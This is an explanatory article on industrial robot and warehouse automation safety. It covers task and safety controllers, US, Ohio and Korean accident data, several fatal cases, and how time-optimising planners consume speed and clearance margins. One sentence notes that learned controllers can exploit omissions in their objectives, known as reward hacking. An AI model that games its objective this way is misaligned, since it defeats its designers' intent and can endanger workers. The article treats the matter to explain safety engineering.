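# Safety of industrial robots and autonomous factory systems: how efficient behaviour becomes harmful and how it is bounded

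## What controls a factory robot, and what keeps it safe?

Industrial robots are programmable machines that move parts, tools and materials in factories and warehouses. The most familiar kind is a jointed arm that welds car bodies, loads other machines or packs goods. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the robot safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator with at least three programmable axes of motion. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a technical guide from the US workplace safety regulator, cites an industry estimate that more than two million were at work by the end of 2018. Many are fast and strong, and they move through a space much larger than their base. Robot safety is the engineering, backed by law, that keeps them from injuring people working around them.

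In one example, a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets. A conveyor carries the boxes through an opening in a fence. At the end of the conveyor, each box interrupts a light beam, which signals its arrival. The arm swings over, lifts the box with a suction gripper, sets it in the next free place on the pallet and swings back. People come in through a gate to clear jams, clean sensors or repair the gripper. The arm, its gripper, the boxes, the conveyor, the fence and the sensors together make up a robot cell. Engineers assess the safety of the whole cell because the arm alone determines little of it. The danger also depends on the load, for example, and ISO contrasts a small but harmful one, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues.

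Traditionally, robot arms are fixed in place behind fences. Other arms share a space with people, and either slow and stop as someone approaches or move gently enough that contact causes no injury. Manufacturers sell many of these as "collaborative robots" or "cobots". ISO avoids the term because, in its view, only a complete application can be collaborative. For example, an otherwise gentle arm is dangerous when its gripper holds a knife. Other machines travel. Automatic guided vehicles are driverless trucks that follow a set guide-path, while mobile robots find their own way around a building and steer around obstacles. When a mobile robot carries an arm, the 2025 standard covers the arm and leaves driving hazards to other standards.

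### Where the motion comes from

The task controller is the hardware and software that determine how a machine moves to do its job. In the palletising cell, it reads the light beam and the angle of each joint, works out the next movement and sends commands to the motors. Controllers differ from one robot to another in how they work out that movement.

Most robots repeat a program that a person has taught them. The programmer stands near the arm and uses a teach pendant, a portable control box, to move it from point to point while the controller stores the positions. During teaching, the arm may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the programmer holds a switch in its middle position; letting go or squeezing hard stops the arm. In automatic mode, the arm runs through the stored points at working speed. OSHA considers this motion predictable as long as the workpieces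 and surroundings stay the same, but cautions that complex programs contain movements that happen rarely. For example, our palletiser might fetch a cardboard sheet after every layer, crossing a corner of the cell that it had not entered during the previous dozen boxes, and someone who had watched only those boxes would have no reason to expect it.

When boxes arrive in mixed sizes and at odd angles, engineers cannot teach the robot every movement in advance, so the task controller has to compute a motion plan. It starts from the arm's present position, the place where the box should go and a geometric model of the cell. It searches for paths that avoid everything in the model and selects the one that scores best on some measure, often travel time. Because the path may change with every box, engineers cannot list the paths beforehand, but they can still inspect the model and the selection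 rule. The planner treats anything missing from the model as empty space.

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training. Engineers might start with a neural network, a very large adjustable formula that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands. They adjust it until it reproduces recorded demonstrations, or they run it through many trials and reinforce whatever earns a high numerical reward. The resulting controller may cope with crushed or badly taped boxes that a hand-written program could not handle. But its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that an inspector cannot read like a list of instructions, and test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in situations unlike those tested.

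### What an objective leaves out

A planner or a learning system needs an objective: the quantity it is set to make as large or as small as possible. For the palletiser, engineers might choose to minimise

J = T + aE,

where T is the time a movement takes, E is the energy it uses and a sets how many seconds a unit of energy is worth. Suppose one path takes 3.0 seconds and keeps well clear of the gate, and another takes 2.8 seconds and passes the gate at head height. If both use the same energy, the planner selects the second. The formula has no term for heads.

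Engineers can add a penalty for closeness to people, but the planner can apply it only if a sensor detects where they are, and the penalty needs a weight. Let R be the estimated chance of hitting someone and write J = T + aE + wR. Whatever finite value the engineers choose for w, a large enough saving in time will outweigh some added risk. It is better to forbid every movement for which R exceeds a limit, although R is still an estimate that depends on the sensors and on the situations somebody thought to include. The designers also want stable stacks, undamaged boxes, a gripper that lasts, room for a technician to step back, and other things they will think of only when they see a machine do the opposite. An objective contains only a few measured quantities, so it always leaves out some of what the designers want. Learned controllers sometimes score well by exploiting these omissions, a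 behaviour known as reward hacking.

A taught program contains no such formula, yet it has the same gap. The programmer wanted the boxes stacked quickly and nobody hurt, but the controller stores only a series of positions and speeds. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2010), the general standard on machine design, ranks safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use, then cost. That ranking guides the people who design the machine, but it isn't part of the task controller unless they build it in.

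### Faults and omissions

A machine can hurt someone through a fault or an omission. A fault is something not working as it should, such as a stuck valve, a broken cable, or a program error that sends the arm where nobody intended. An omission occurs when the machine correctly follows instructions that don't account for the person in the way.

OSHA describes an accident of the second sort in which a service worker was cleaning the reflector of a light beam while the robot was in automatic mode. The clean reflector restored the signal, so the robot resumed its programmed path and its arm struck the worker. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a similar accident in 1987, involving a palletiser that stacked bags without a robot arm. A worker went in to clear a jam that had stopped the machine. He shifted a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking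 a light beam, and the machine started. It compressed his head, torso and limbs until part of his body apparently interrupted a beam and stopped it again. He survived with several fractures. The report mentions no broken component and attributes the accident to inadequate engineering safeguards.

ISO notes that a start during the normal sequence of an automatic cycle is not unintended, but that the operator may well not expect it, and it prescribes safeguards for that case. More reliable parts would not help, because they make faults rarer, and even a perfectly reliable machine repeats an omission every time the same situation comes up.

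Some real accidents are hard to classify as either faults or omissions. In November 2023, a robot that stacked boxes of bell peppers in Goseong, South Korea, killed a robotics company employee who had come to check its sensors. The Korea Times (2023) relayed an early account that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. *Industrial Robot Crushes Worker in South Korea* (VOA Learning English, 2023) reported that police then said he had approached with a box in his hands, which could have set off the arm. Early evidence led police to suspect human error more than the robot, though they were still examining whether it was defective or badly designed. The death resulted from an omission if the sensor correctly detected the box he was carrying, but from a fault if it registered a box that wasn't there. Police also said the robot was not AI-powered, so this kind of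 accident can happen without a learned controller.

### The safety controller

A task controller's instructions can't cover everything, so engineers add a second controller, the safety controller, with a much smaller job. It reads a few inputs, such as the gate switch, the emergency stop buttons and the arm's speed, and compares them with fixed limits. It can slow or stop the machine whatever the task controller commands. When someone opens the gate of the palletising cell, the safety controller stops the arm, even halfway through placing a box.

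Engineers call each such protective action a safety function. Examples are stopping the robot when the gate opens and holding the arm below 250 millimetres per second during teaching. The low speed protects the programmer only if something other than the task program checks it. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase the risk. These functions therefore have to meet stricter design and testing rules than the rest of the control system, including grades called Performance Levels, which specify how rarely they may fail dangerously.

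This strictness is practical because the safety system is simple. A gate switch has two positions and the arm is either allowed to run or not, so engineers can go through the combinations, work out what happens when each wire or relay fails, and make sure the failure stops the arm. They could not do this for software that recognises boxes and plans paths, and they would have to start again after every update. Independence matters because if one program both stacked boxes and monitored the gate, a crash in the stacking could also disable the gate check. OSHA accordingly defines a limiting device, which stops a robot at the edge of its permitted space, as independent of both the control program and the application programs. The two controllers may still share a cabinet, as long as a failure of one cannot disable the other.

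A fence and a gate switch also work equally well whether the robot runs a learned controller or a taught program, because neither safeguard relies on predicting the robot's path. Similarly, the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that the control systems of machines with "self-evolving" behaviour not cause actions beyond the defined task and movement space.

A safety controller's weakness is that it acts only on the inputs connected to it. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed by pallet lift* describes a 1996 accident involving a computer-operated soft drink palletiser. The machine's gates had interlocks, which stop a machine or keep it from starting while a guard is open, but one other opening had none. A worker entered through that opening to clear a photoelectric cell, the computer attempted to reset its cycle, and the pallet lift came down on him.

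With a proper interlock, closing the gate allows the machine to run again but does not start it, since the gate may have closed behind someone who is still inside. An interlock triggers a protective stop, which comes from the safeguard itself, whereas an emergency stop requires a person to press a button. The European Union treats emergency stops as a backup for other safeguards, never as a replacement for them.

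Even a good interlock may not be enough during repairs and cleaning, because the machine can still have power, compressed air or a raised load. Lockout means cutting off the energy supply and locking it off before anyone starts work, so that neither a signal nor a colleague at the control panel can restart the machine. OSHA's *Employee killed when crushed in palletizer* describes a 1991 accident in which a worker cleaning around a palletiser entered it without locking it out. The machine cycled and crushed the worker between its frame and the pallet hoist.

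### From hazard to protective measure

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. The palletiser's swinging arm is a hazard even when nobody is around, but the risk depends on who goes near it, how often, and what would happen to them. ISO assumes that any hazard on a machine will sooner or later cause harm if nobody takes protective measures.

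Engineers assess each task by estimating how bad an injury could be, how often the task exposes someone to the hazard, and whether the person could get out of the way. OSHA says the list of tasks should include jobs unrelated to the robot, such as replacing a lamp above the cell. The resulting level of risk determines how reliable each safety function has to be.

Manufacturers then choose safety measures, in an order set by the European Union's regulation. It requires them first to eliminate hazards, or reduce them as far as possible, through the design itself, then to protect people against the hazards that remain, and finally to inform users of the leftover risk and any training or protective equipment they need. For the palletiser, the first step might be to straighten the conveyor so that boxes stop jamming, or to move the sensor that needs cleaning outside the fence. Either change gives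 workers one less reason to go inside. The second step adds the fence, the gate interlock and the light curtain, and the third adds signs, written procedures and training courses.

This ranking is based on experience. ISO (2003) explained that properties built into the machine tend to stay effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards may fail or people may defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. OSHA's guide therefore rules out warnings and instructions as the main protection wherever the initial risk is medium or higher. The palletiser's gate still needs a notice about lockout, since someone will eventually have to go inside, but the notice protects only the people who read and follow it.

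## How do factory robots injure and kill people?

The most careful US count found that robots kill fewer than two people a year at work. Most of the victims had gone close to the machine for a short job, such as clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Injuries are far more common and more varied, and some have nothing to do with the robot's motion. These figures come from records that were not designed for studying robots, so they depend on how researchers found their cases.

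### Deaths in the United States

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a census of fatal injuries at work, with a short written description of each death, but it had no separate code for robots. Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, therefore searched the descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and for combinations such as "lifting arm" with "palletizer". Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), then read every match and dropped those in which no robot played a part, including some where the word appeared only because the dead person's usual job involved robots.

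The remaining 41 deaths were spread over 26 years. Stationary robots were involved in 34 of them (83%) and mobile robots in seven. According to the descriptions, 32 deaths (78%) involved direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Twenty-four descriptions mentioned maintenance, and of the 17 that specified the kind, 12 involved unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Thirty-two of the deaths were in manufacturing. Ohio and Michigan, where much of the car industry is located, had six deaths each.

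Layne treats the counts based on the descriptions as minimums, because a short description may leave out what the person was doing. The descriptions became more detailed over time, and the share mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. Better reporting could explain much of that rise, in which case the true share for the whole period is probably well above the 59% that Layne counted. He also thinks the search missed some deaths because it left out terms such as "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot".

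In 2017 the same institute, NIOSH, had announced a higher count of 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. ISHN's *Man v. machine* (2017), a report in a safety trade magazine, traced that figure to the same census. Layne covered two more years but found 20 fewer deaths, and his paper does not explain the gap. He may have used a narrower definition of a robot, since he notes that no clear one exists, but this is a guess. Neither number should be treated as exact.

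Keyword searches also return cases that don't belong. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for "robot" include 20 accidents from January 2019 to February 2024, nine of them marked as fatal. One of the nine people died of natural causes. Another died while lubricating machine rollers and a third in a "wind-up machine", and the titles alone don't make clear what a robot had to do with either death.

### Injuries that people survive

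US employers must notify OSHA when a work accident puts someone in hospital or causes the loss of a finger, limb or eye. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly broken legs and feet. This difference fits how the machines move, since a fixed arm closes on whatever reaches into its workspace, while a vehicle hits people near the floor. Sanders and colleagues therefore call for guards and collision avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

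Less serious injuries appear in insurance claims. *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) searched the records of the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible claims. Three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076 as robot-related. In 85% of these, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of the claims, overexertion 21%, and falls, slips and trips 11%. The count includes workers who strain their backs loading parts for a robot. In at least 19% of the claims, the robot had no power at the time.

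Suresh and colleagues classify three-quarters of the claims as "collaborative". This category includes assembly, welding and material handling in a shared workspace, and the claims go back to 2001, when cobots were not yet common, so not all of them can be attributed to cobots. Six workers with permanent total disability account for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, analysed South Korean national data on 369 robot accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019. The machine caught or crushed part of the body in 52% of the accidents and collided with the person in 36%. Hands and fingers were injured most often (31%), followed by the head and face (24%) and the neck, shoulders and chest (22%).

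Of the Korean accidents, 43% happened during maintenance, 11% during installation or preparation, and 46% while the robot was in operation. Lee and colleagues describe what the operators injured during operation were doing as abnormal jobs, typically picking out a foreign object without properly stopping the robot, checking whether products were in good order, or taking emergency measures. Production was running, but the operators had stepped in to fix something. This largely reconciles the 46% figure with *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, in which Patrick Davison of the Robotic Industries Association, a trade body, says that serious injuries are very unlikely during production. Davison's claim also covers only serious injuries, while the Korean figures mix serious and lesser ones.

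### Four deaths

The earliest known robot death in the United States happened at a Ford plant in 1979. According to Layne, an arm that retrieved parts struck the worker and kept working, and nobody found the victim for another 30 minutes. Layne's account is too brief to establish why the worker was in the way or whether anything had failed.

The second case is much better documented, because NIOSH sent a team to the factory. In July 1984, at a Michigan company that made metal parts by die casting, a hydraulic robot was taking castings out of a machine, dipping them in a cooling tank and feeding them to a trimming press. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute. A safety rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the robot's working area. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) reports that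 the rail left openings 32 and 19 inches wide next to the other machines.

A 34-year-old operator with 15 years' experience got past the rail while the robot was running. Nobody knows why, but he had an air hose with him and may have been blowing scrap metal off the floor. The rear end of the robot swung round and pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, because its program was still driving it along its path. The worker at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before going to look. Colleagues could not move the robot off him with its teach pendant, and a manager finally freed him using the pendant from another robot. He died five days later.

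Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the operator's behaviour may have been the major factor. He had finished a week-long training course three weeks earlier, and coworkers had warned him about going in while the robot was running. But the pole deserves at least as much attention, because the company had installed it to stop the arm if it moved erratically, and it created a crushing point during normal operation. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), an official account of the case, adds that neither the operator nor his coworkers seem to have recognised the danger between the pole and the back of the robot, which people tend to assume is safe. The company replaced the rail with a chain-link fence, and the investigators advised against using such poles at all.

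The third death occurred on March 29, 2018, in a cell with three robots. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, an entry in a public register of robot accidents, summarises it from an OSHA record. A 63-year-old worker entered the cell to adjust a sensor, then told the operator to restart the equipment. The worker wanted to watch it run and confirm that the problem was fixed. The robots completed two full cycles without incident. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area. The robot came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in position, and a probe on the jig pierced the skull. The accident happened during the check after the adjustment, a check that is difficult to do from outside the fence if the fault is small and far away.

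The most recent of the four happened on September 21, 2026, at a plant in Goseong run by Ottogi SF, an affiliate of the South Korean food company Ottogi. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) relays the company's disclosure. Two workers entered the area of a palletising robot to check a fault. When they had finished, one came out, assumed the other had too, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and trapped the second man, a contractor's employee in his forties, between its arm and a pallet. He died four days later in intensive care.

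Reports differ on what he was doing when the robot moved. An iNews24 article, *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026), says he had stayed behind to tidy products on the pallet after workers had been told to leave. Two days later, the broadcaster KNN reported the labour ministry's preliminary findings in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황* (최, 2026). According to those findings, nobody had applied the lockout and warning tags that such repairs require, and the man's regular job, driving a forklift, did not involve maintaining robots. The police and the ministry were then still investigating how he had come to be assigned to the check and whether anyone was supervising it.

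With lockout, nothing would have happened when his colleague pressed the reset button. Engineers can also position and design the button so that a restart requires a check of the whole cell.

### Were the machines working as programmed?

A robot moved under its own power in 78% of the deaths in Layne's data, but he did not record whether the cause was a correct program, a broken valve or a software error. His figures therefore can't show whether robots kill people while working exactly as programmed, as is often said, and the evidence has to come from individual cases.

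The robot in the 1984 case was clearly following its program, and the robots in the 2018 case seem to have been too, since they had just completed two normal cycles. Sanderson and colleagues recount two similar deaths in Japan. A repairman climbed a fence around a running robot, which pushed him into a grinding machine. Another worker climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part and was crushed.

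In other cases, a sensor signal appears to have set off the movement. In Nebraska in 1999, according to NIOSH, a worker's foot tripped a light sensor and a computer-controlled platform came down on his head. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) describes the death of a warehouse worker in 2015 under the forks of a driverless forklift. The forklift had stopped because it detected an obstacle, probably a torn piece of plastic, and it was designed to resume automatically once the obstacle was gone unless someone had pressed the emergency stop. Investigators believe that he pulled the plastic away while kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensor did not reach. The 2016 death of a 20-year-old woman at an Alabama car parts plant may be another such case. She had entered a robot station to clear a sensor fault on a stopped line, and the robot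 restarted abruptly. *OSHA Cites Alabama Plant for Hazards After Robotic Machine Kills Woman* (Claims Journal, 2016) reports that OSHA faulted the company for lacking procedures to prevent start-up during maintenance, but does not explain what triggered the restart.

Sometimes a person starts the robot, as at Ottogi. SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock*, a safety consultancy's account of a death in December 2024, describes a very similar case. Sensors at the entrance had stopped the robot when an 18-year-old went in to work on another sensor, and a colleague who didn't know he was there reset the machine from the control panel. One of the early Japanese deaths also happened this way, and in another the victim restarted the robot himself before he was fully clear of it. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* on a death in 1994 describes a man who apparently activated the robot by accident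 while he was holding its controls and bending over a wheel to check the wheel's settings.

None of these accounts gives a broken part or a program error as the cause of the fatal movement. In many of them, a fault such as a bad sensor or a jam led the person to enter the cell, and the robot then made a normal movement. More reliable equipment would therefore have prevented some of these deaths by removing the need to enter the cell.

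There may be exceptions. ISHN mentions a lawsuit over the death of a woman whose colleagues found her only after she had died. The suit alleges that several safety mechanisms failed, and it is unclear how the robot entered the area where she was.

The Korean data give a rough upper limit on the share of accidents caused by technical faults. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, most often entering a dangerous place, and 132 to unsafe conditions. The unsafe conditions include 35 cases of "maloperation", a category that covers both workers' mistakes and robot malfunctions, and 26 involving faulty correction or breakdown. If all 61 of those cases were technical faults, faults caused about 17% of the accidents. Counting every unsafe condition as a fault raises the share to 36%, but this is implausible because 29 of them were troubleshooting. Both limits depend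 on the original classification, and it is easy to label an accident "unsafe behaviour" when the injured person should not have been near the machine. Lee and colleagues trace much of that behaviour to haste and tight deadlines.

The detailed cases may not be typical either. Investigators write up accidents that carry a lesson, and an inspector who finds that nobody used lockout can establish a violation without examining the controller. So the claim holds for most of the deaths described in detail, but nobody has measured how often it holds among all robot deaths. Nor does it mean that the machine's designers are blameless. If a cell works as programmed but restarts at the press of a button while someone is inside, that is a reason to change its design.

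### What the counts leave out

None of these totals measures the risk of working near a robot. That would require dividing the number of accidents by the number of robots or, better, by the hours people spend within their reach. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish rate of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977, but it covers accidents of all kinds and machines that are no longer in use. Lee and colleagues say South Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but this comparison of counts is weak evidence about safety because Korean factories also use unusually many robots.

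Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years of the study period and 22 in the second 13, while yearly installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, unless little of that growth was in US factories. In Ohio, claims from manufacturing dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues think that newer safety standards may have contributed, but they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers. A smaller workforce would also have lowered the count, as would the pandemic in 2020.

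Data on hours of exposure could do the most to change estimates of how dangerous maintenance is. Suppose that maintenance accounts for half of the deaths at a group of plants, but only one in fifty of the hours people spend within reach of a robot. An hour of maintenance would then be 49 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If maintenance took up half of the hours, it would be no more dangerous than other work. The published studies give maintenance's share of accidents but not its share of hours, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

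The records don't include near misses. A worker who steps back in time files no claim, and the employer has no severe injury to report. Colleagues of the operator killed in 1984 had previously seen him inside the working area while the robot was running, and those visits would have gone unrecorded if he had not died. For the same reason, the records can't show how often a fence or a protective stop has prevented an injury or death.

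The records also contain almost no information about learned controllers. Layne judged that most of his cases involved traditional industrial robots, and his data end in 2017. Suresh and colleagues had only one to three sentences per claim. They sorted the claims by whether the robot was mobile, shared its workspace, stood in a cage and had power, but not by how its controller worked. They suggest that injury reports should include the robot's model number, which would help with many questions but would reveal little about the controller, because the same arm can run a taught program in one factory and a neural network in another. An investigator would need to know what software was running at the time of the injury and keep a copy of it with the sensor data.

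## Why can a more efficient machine be a more dangerous one?

In most of the deaths that investigators have described in detail, the robot made a normal movement, at a speed and along a path that somebody had chosen beforehand. In some cells, an optimiser such as the motion planner described earlier chooses them. Such a program doesn't learn and may work exactly as intended, but it can still make a machine more dangerous because it will use up any spare speed, strength or distance that its constraints don't preserve.

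### Why the fastest motion lies on a limit

Suppose an engineer asks an optimiser for the shortest possible movement time and allows the arm to accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared. If a motion stays below this and every other limit throughout, the optimiser can still speed it up, and it will do so until some limit stops the motion from getting any faster. The engineer may have thought of 4 as the normal value and the rest as a reserve, but the optimiser will use the reserve because the 4 isn't in its instructions.

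This reasoning depends on the objective. If the objective also penalises something that rises with speed, such as energy use, the best motion may stay well inside the limits. An objective based on time alone has no term that favours slower motion.

Researchers have studied this closely for an arm that must follow a fixed path and can vary only its speed along it. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Augmented Dual Dynamic Programming for Optimal Path Parameterization*, explain that the fastest motion pushes speed, acceleration, motor torque and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) to their limits. It need not reach all of them at once. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm to Find Time-Optimal Trajectory of Redundantly Actuated Robots* (2017) gives a formula for the least number of motors running at full strength while the arm speeds up or slows down as hard as it can:

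m − n + p + 1,

where m is the number of motors, n the number of coordinates that describe the machine's position and p the number of constraints linking those coordinates. An ordinary six-joint arm has six motors, six coordinates and no such constraints, so at least one motor is at its limit. On other stretches of the path, the arm may simply be running at its top permitted speed.

If a joint has more friction than the controller's model allows for, and the motor is already at full strength, the motor can't push harder to keep the arm from falling behind or straying from its path. *Real-time Acceleration-continuous Path-constrained Trajectory Planning With Built-in Tradability Between Cruise and Time-optimal* (2018) warns of a large loss of accuracy for this reason, and Wang and colleagues also mention vibration. Control engineers know these problems well, but it is only an inference that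 they injure people. A straying arm could reach a place that the planner had counted as free, though none of the accident accounts discussed earlier attributes an injury to this.

### A one-metre move

Speed itself matters even when the arm follows its path perfectly. Take an arm that moves a distance d in time T, starting and ending at rest. It gains speed evenly during the first half of the time and loses it evenly during the second. Its average speed is d/T and its peak speed is twice that, 2d/T. Since it reaches the peak in a time of T/2, its acceleration is

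(2d/T) ÷ (T/2) = 4d/T².

For a move of 1 metre in 1.0 second, the peak speed is 2.0 metres per second and the acceleration is 4.0 metres per second squared. If an optimiser cuts the time to 0.8 seconds, the peak speed rises to 2.5 and the acceleration to 6.25.

Raising an arm's peak speed from 2 to 2.5 metres per second, a 25% increase, lets it finish a move in 20% less time. But kinetic energy and braking distance at a given deceleration both grow with the square of speed, so at peak speed they rise by 56%. If the moving parts and their load weigh 20 kilograms, the energy goes from 40 to 62.5 joules. With brakes that slow the arm at 10 metres per second squared, the braking distance goes from 20 to 31 centimetres. The arm also travels between the moment a sensor detects a person and the moment the brakes act, but that distance grows only in proportion to speed, by 25%. The total stopping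 distance therefore rises by between 25% and 56%, and the required separation between arm and person rises with it.

A speed limit would prevent the increase in energy, but not necessarily the shorter time. With a cap of 2.0 metres per second, the arm can still finish in 0.8 seconds by accelerating for 0.3 seconds, cruising for 0.2 and braking for 0.3. This requires an acceleration of 6.7 metres per second squared, more than before, which makes a suction gripper more likely to drop a box. To keep the move at 1.0 second, the engineer also has to cap acceleration at 4.0 metres per second squared.

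This physics applies to any robot arm. But accident records are little help in estimating how many injuries a slower cycle would prevent, because they seldom include the robot's speed.

### Paths that pass close to obstacles

A robot's shortest path often grazes the obstacles it goes around, like a string pulled tight around the corners of furniture. *A Little More, a Lot Better* (2010), a study of path quality, notes that the aim of a short path therefore conflicts with the aim of high clearance, which is the distance from the robot to the nearest obstacle.

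A path with almost no clearance is fine as long as the planner's model is exact. In *Click & go*, the robot manufacturer ABB describes a planning tool that produces particularly short paths, and the company guarantees that the "nominal path", meaning the planned one, is free of collisions. If a box sits 3 centimetres off-centre in the gripper, or somebody has moved a post since the last survey of the cell, the robot or box may hit the post on a path planned to clear it by 2 centimetres.

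Raising a robot's speed can also change its path. A Mitsubishi robot manual on ManualsOnline warns that the arm's path may vary with the set speed, especially in how far it cuts corners. The manual therefore tells users to start automatic operation slowly and speed up gradually while watching for interference with nearby equipment. A programmer who checks clearances only at teaching speed may miss interference that occurs at working speed.

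The quickest path also may not be the one a bystander expects. Robot programmers can order a straight-line move or a point-to-point move, in which each joint turns from its old angle to its new one. SEW-Eurodrive's *G0 Point control behavior (PTP)*, a page from a drive manufacturer's manual, explains that the robot generally leaves the direct line to reach the highest possible speed. If the palletising arm holds a box 1.5 metres from its base and makes a quarter turn to reach the pallet, the straight line between the two places is 1.06 metres from the base at its closest. In a point-to-point move, the box follows an arc 1.5 metres from the base, so halfway through it is 44 centimetres outside that line. Someone standing just beyond the line would be in its way.

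The 1984 death in Michigan, where the rear end of the robot pinned the operator, shows that an unexpected sweep can kill. But that robot was repeating a taught program, and nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone chose its path to save time, so the link between optimised paths and such deaths still rests on engineering reasoning.

### Dense fleets

In a warehouse with hundreds of mobile robots, most of the obstacles are other robots. Researchers call the problem of planning their routes multi-agent path finding. They usually divide the floor into squares and time into steps, then look for routes that take every robot to its goal without collisions. *Ten Problems in Geobotics* (2024) lists efficiently balancing path length against clearance as an open problem, even for only two moving discs.

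Warehouse owners can lower operating costs and use less floor space by packing robots and goods tightly, according to *MAPF-HD* (2025). *Complete, Scalable, and Robust Prioritized Planning for Multi-Robot Ordered Storage and Retrieval* (2026) describes storage density and retrieval speed as competing goals. Conventional warehouses keep aisles and buffer zones free for the robots, but this space is wasted if the objective counts only stored goods.

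Routes have margins in time as well as in space. Suppose one robot is due to occupy a crossing at step 10 and another at step 11. If the first is one step late, they collide. A k-robust plan guards against this by staying free of collisions even if robots fall up to k steps behind. For k = 2, the second robot must stay away until step 13, so it loses two steps even when no robot is late. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) identifies less efficient plans as the disadvantage of this method. A planner that minimises travel time without this requirement does not reserve those extra steps.

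*TRACS* (2026) reports simulations of five planners with fleets of 100, 500 and 1,000 robots. Its own planner was the only one to keep a 100% success rate at every fleet size, and its robots also had the lowest total travel times. But they got in each other's way more often than under the other planners, and the number of these events grew faster with fleet size. The events were mainly robots queueing for a place, which is a minor problem. Still, a fleet run this way relies more on local traffic rules to keep robots apart, so if those rules failed, there would be more situations in which robots could crash, though the simulations did not test this.

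### The Erith warehouse fire

On July 16, 2021, robots collided at an Ocado warehouse in Erith, south-east London, and the warehouse caught fire. Ocado is a British online grocery company whose robots run on rails on top of a grid. They lift plastic bins from stacks up to 21 deep below the grid and carry them to people who pack the orders.

*Hives of activity*, published in the engineering magazine Ingenia the year before the fire, describes two grids, each with more than 1,700 robots that passed one another at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres between them. The central control system contacted every robot ten times a second, and a robot at that speed travels 80 centimetres between contacts. Safety therefore depended on the control system giving each robot permission to move to a particular place, rather than on robots dodging each other. Each robot reported when it had left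 a square so that another could enter. This was supposed to prevent collisions even if a robot broke down. Paul Clarke, then Ocado's chief technology officer, told the magazine that robots moving independently could never have achieved the required throughput.

Three robots still collided, and a fire broke out. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), about 800 staff had left the building before the crews arrived, and nobody was reported hurt. Around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado first said that the collision appeared to have caused the fire, as Logistics Manager's *Three AMRs collide resulting in fire at Ocado Erith warehouse* reported. Ten days after the fire, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) said the collision had caused the fire and put the damage at less than 1%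 of the grid.

Neither statement explains why the robots collided. The next day, the fire brigade listed the cause as under investigation, and no later finding appears to be public. There may be an unpublished one, since the London Fire Brigade said in reply to a question about a bus fire in 2022 that it charges for fire reports and doesn't release them under freedom of information law. The collision and the fire are therefore documented only by the company's account, and nothing public shows that efficiency played a part.

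Efficiency could have contributed to the collision. If a wheel slipped and a robot slid past its square, it would have slid farther at high speed, and dense traffic would have made it more likely that a second robot, and then a third, was nearby. But a broken part or a software error could have caused the same collision in a slower, emptier system. A fault caused Ocado's previous large fire, which destroyed its Andover warehouse in 2019. BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault* reported that a charging unit had failed and set fire to the plastic lid of a robot.

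Density may have mattered more once the fire started. The brigade described the Erith fire as "very deep seated", and tightly packed stacks leave little room to reach the seat of a fire. Ingenia lists customer demand, floor space and bin strength among the factors in choosing 21 bins per stack. It does not mention fire as a factor, although its list may be incomplete. However, Ocado had changed its fire precautions after Andover, and the Fire Protection Association's *Ocado Case Study* credits those changes with helping to contain the fire at Erith.

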